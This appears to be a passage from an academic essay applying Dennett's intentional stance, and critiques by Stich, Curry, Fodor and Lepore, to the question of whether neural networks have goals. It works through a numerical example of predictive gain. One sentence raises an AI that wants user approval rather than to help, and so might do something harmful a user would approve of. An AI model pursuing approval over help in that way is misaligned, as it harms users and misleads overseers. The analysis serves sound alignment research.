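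Dennett thought the comparison hid a real disagreement. In his example, Brown and Jones have each worked out what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Their interpretations mostly match, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones doesn't. If she does, Jones can attribute his mistake to noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Each is right in some of their disagreements, and there may be no pattern that would help either to improve. Dennett held that in such a case there is no further fact about which interpretation gives Ella's real beliefs.

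Researchers could move the coin to test which of two goals better predicted the behavior of the agent trained to collect it. In Dennett's example, every test has already taken place, and the two interpretations still predict equally well.

A made-up example shows what such a tie means for a no-goals claim. Suppose a network makes 1,000 two-way choices. Two goal attributions predict the same choice 900 times, and they are right in 850 of those cases. They disagree in the other 100, where each is right half the time, so each is right 90 percent of the time overall. Suppose also that the best goal-free rule is right 80 percent of the time, and that a forecaster can't tell in advance which choices the rule will get wrong.

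| What the forecaster uses | Error per choice, in bits |
|---|---|
| The best goal-free rule | 0.72 |
| Either goal attribution | 0.47 |
| Both goal attributions | 0.38 |

These results don't show which goal the network has. But either attribution reduces the error by at least 0.25 bits, so the claim that it has no goals is false. The forecaster doesn't need to choose between the attributions and does better using both, because their agreement is a sign that a prediction is more reliable. If neither had improved on the rule, there would be no reason to ask which goal the network has.

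Dennett argued in 1981 that if two interpretations are about equally good and better than any others, that is itself an objective fact. He allowed that people from different cultures, with different interests, might attribute quite different beliefs to the same person, but he thought there would still be a fact about how well each set of beliefs predicted the person's behavior.

Indeterminacy matters much more to someone who has found that a network has goals and wants to know which ones. "It wants to help the user" and "it wants the user's approval" might predict a network's past behaviour equally well, but they lead to different predictions about what it will do when a user would approve of something harmful.

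A no-goals claim can also be indeterminate in a different way, because it can be unclear what counts as mentioning a goal. Two researchers could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether "it gives the answer that the evidence supports" belongs in the goal-free baseline. Measuring the predictive gain more precisely won't resolve this disagreement, so they have to agree on how to classify such descriptions before they start.

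### Whose standard of rationality?

To predict a network from a goal, a forecaster has to decide how a rational agent would pursue it. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, argues that Dennett never gives a usable standard of rationality. Perfect rationality is too strict. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little in change, the customer will probably assume that the boy isn't yet good at sums. But a perfectly rational boy couldn't make that mistake, so a customer who assumed perfect rationality would have to suppose that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is cheating.

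Dennett could allow for some mistakes, but it is hard to say how many. Stich quotes Dennett's comparison of this allowance to a chess rule that would permit a certain number of illegal moves. The standard is even less clear for other animals. Stich asks whether a frog ought to believe that an insect is flying off to the right, that there is food there, or only that flicking its tongue will bring it something tasty.

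According to Stich, we actually measure others "against ourselves". We understand the boy because we make similar mistakes, and we struggle to attribute beliefs to anyone who reasons very differently. Stich calls this "Protagorean parochialism", after Protagoras, who said that man is the measure of all things. In *Interpretivism and norms*, Curry (2020) draws on evidence that people use many standards when they attribute beliefs. He concludes that philosophers with views like Dennett's should accept the "intersubjective indeterminacy of belief".

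Anyone who judges a network by intuition could miss a goal it is pursuing if its mistakes are very unlike human ones. Researchers can instead write down their standard, as Orseau and colleagues do with their error rate ε and MacDermott and colleagues do with their rationality parameter β. Neither parameter requires the mistakes to look human.

Each pairing of a goal with a standard of rationality yields forecasts, and their accuracy doesn't depend on who proposed the pairing. Parochialism affects which pairings people think to try. It also makes a no-goals claim harder to establish, because the claim has to rule out even goals that a network pursues by reasoning no human would follow.

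Fodor and Lepore doubt that a predictor needs to assume rationality. They are criticising the *principle of charity*, which tells an interpreter to treat a creature's beliefs as mostly true and coherent by the interpreter's own standards. People confidently predict that the moon will look larger to their friends when it is near the horizon, and this prediction doesn't depend on assuming that their friends are rational. A chess player can predict that an opponent who always falls for a certain trap will fall for it again, without knowing what is wrong with the opponent's planning. Fodor and Lepore think that attributing beliefs would have some predictive value even if people drew the obvious conclusion from their beliefs only 87 percent of the time.

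Dennett replied that nobody could arrive at the figure of 87 percent without first establishing what people believe. He imagined a 999-page true-or-false questionnaire. Suppose some people tick "true" for p and for "if p, then q", but 13 percent of the time tick "false" for q. That would be excellent evidence that they had misunderstood the sentences, and so didn't hold the beliefs in question. Dennett thought that the moon illusion and the chess player's weakness were facts about how people's minds are built, and so belonged to the design stance.

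The dispute affects what a researcher should put in the baseline. A fair baseline for a chess program should include its known weaknesses, such as "it falls for this trap", because these descriptions mention no goal. In a position that the known weaknesses don't cover, the forecaster has to work out what a player who wants to win would do, and the forecast will depend on how rational the forecaster takes the program to be.
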